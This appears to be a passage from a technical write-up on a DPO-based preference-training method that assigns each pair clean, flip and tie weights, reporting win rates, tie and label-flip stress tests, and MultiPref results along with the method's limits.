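Here w₁, w₂ and w₃ are starting weights, and τ and τ′ control how quickly the scores change with z. The final weights are the exponentials of the three scores, each divided by their sum. Training begins with ordinary DPO and adds these corrections later, because the margins mean little at first.

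This works well as a training method. Across 57 combinations of datasets, models and benchmarks, its answers beat those of ordinary DPO 60.5% of the time on average, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. A reward model judged the answers.

For the stress test, the researchers replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs whose two responses had equal scores. With no added ties, the new method beat DPO 58.3% of the time. With 30% ties, it beat DPO trained on the same data 68.5% of the time. RE-PO, a related method without a tie state, reached 51.6%. Some of the new method's rise may come from DPO getting worse as ties were added.

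The result also doesn't show that the method recognises ties. The researchers used a model trained on the original data to compute the weights for the added ties and for ordinary pairs.

| State | Mean weight, added ties | Mean weight, ordinary pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.711 | 0.789 |
| Flip | 0.194 | 0.127 |
| Tie | 0.094 | 0.084 |

On tied pairs, the tie weight rose by 0.010 and the flip weight by 0.067, so the method mostly treated ties as possible errors. This happens because the tie score is highest when a pair's margin equals the average margin, not when it equals zero. For example, if the average margin and the standard deviation are both 2, a pair with a margin of zero has a z of −1. With equal starting weights and both τ and τ′ set to 1, that pair gets a flip weight of 79% and a tie weight of 11%.

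The method is better at finding flips. After the researchers reversed 20% of the labels, the average flip weight was 0.473 for reversed labels and 0.197 for the others. A reversed label ranked above an unchanged one 73% of the time. If the weights follow bell curves, only about 42% of the fifth of labels with the highest weights would be reversed ones. A developer who switched all the labels in that fifth would therefore introduce more errors than they removed, although the softer corrections during training can still help.

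Human data shows a similar pattern for ties. On MultiPref, the mean tie weight was 0.081 for pairs on which the raters were unanimous, 0.090 for pairs on which they diverged and 0.100 for pairs that most called a tie. The order is as expected, and with more than 10,000 pairs the differences are far too consistent to be chance, but they are tiny. Even when most raters called a tie, about 90% of the weight still went to the clean and flip states. Some of the unanimous pairs may also be close calls on which four raters happened to agree, which would make the contrast look smaller than it is.

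These averages show that the tie weight contains some information about closeness, but not that it separates close calls from errors. MultiPref can't be used to test that because it doesn't record which labels are mistakes. On ordinary training data, removing the tie state lowered the average win rate only from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flip state lowered it to 51.6%. Cho and colleagues warn against reading the weights as an audit of the dataset. A test would need pairs with enough repeated human votes to identify the close ones, plus a known set of flipped labels.
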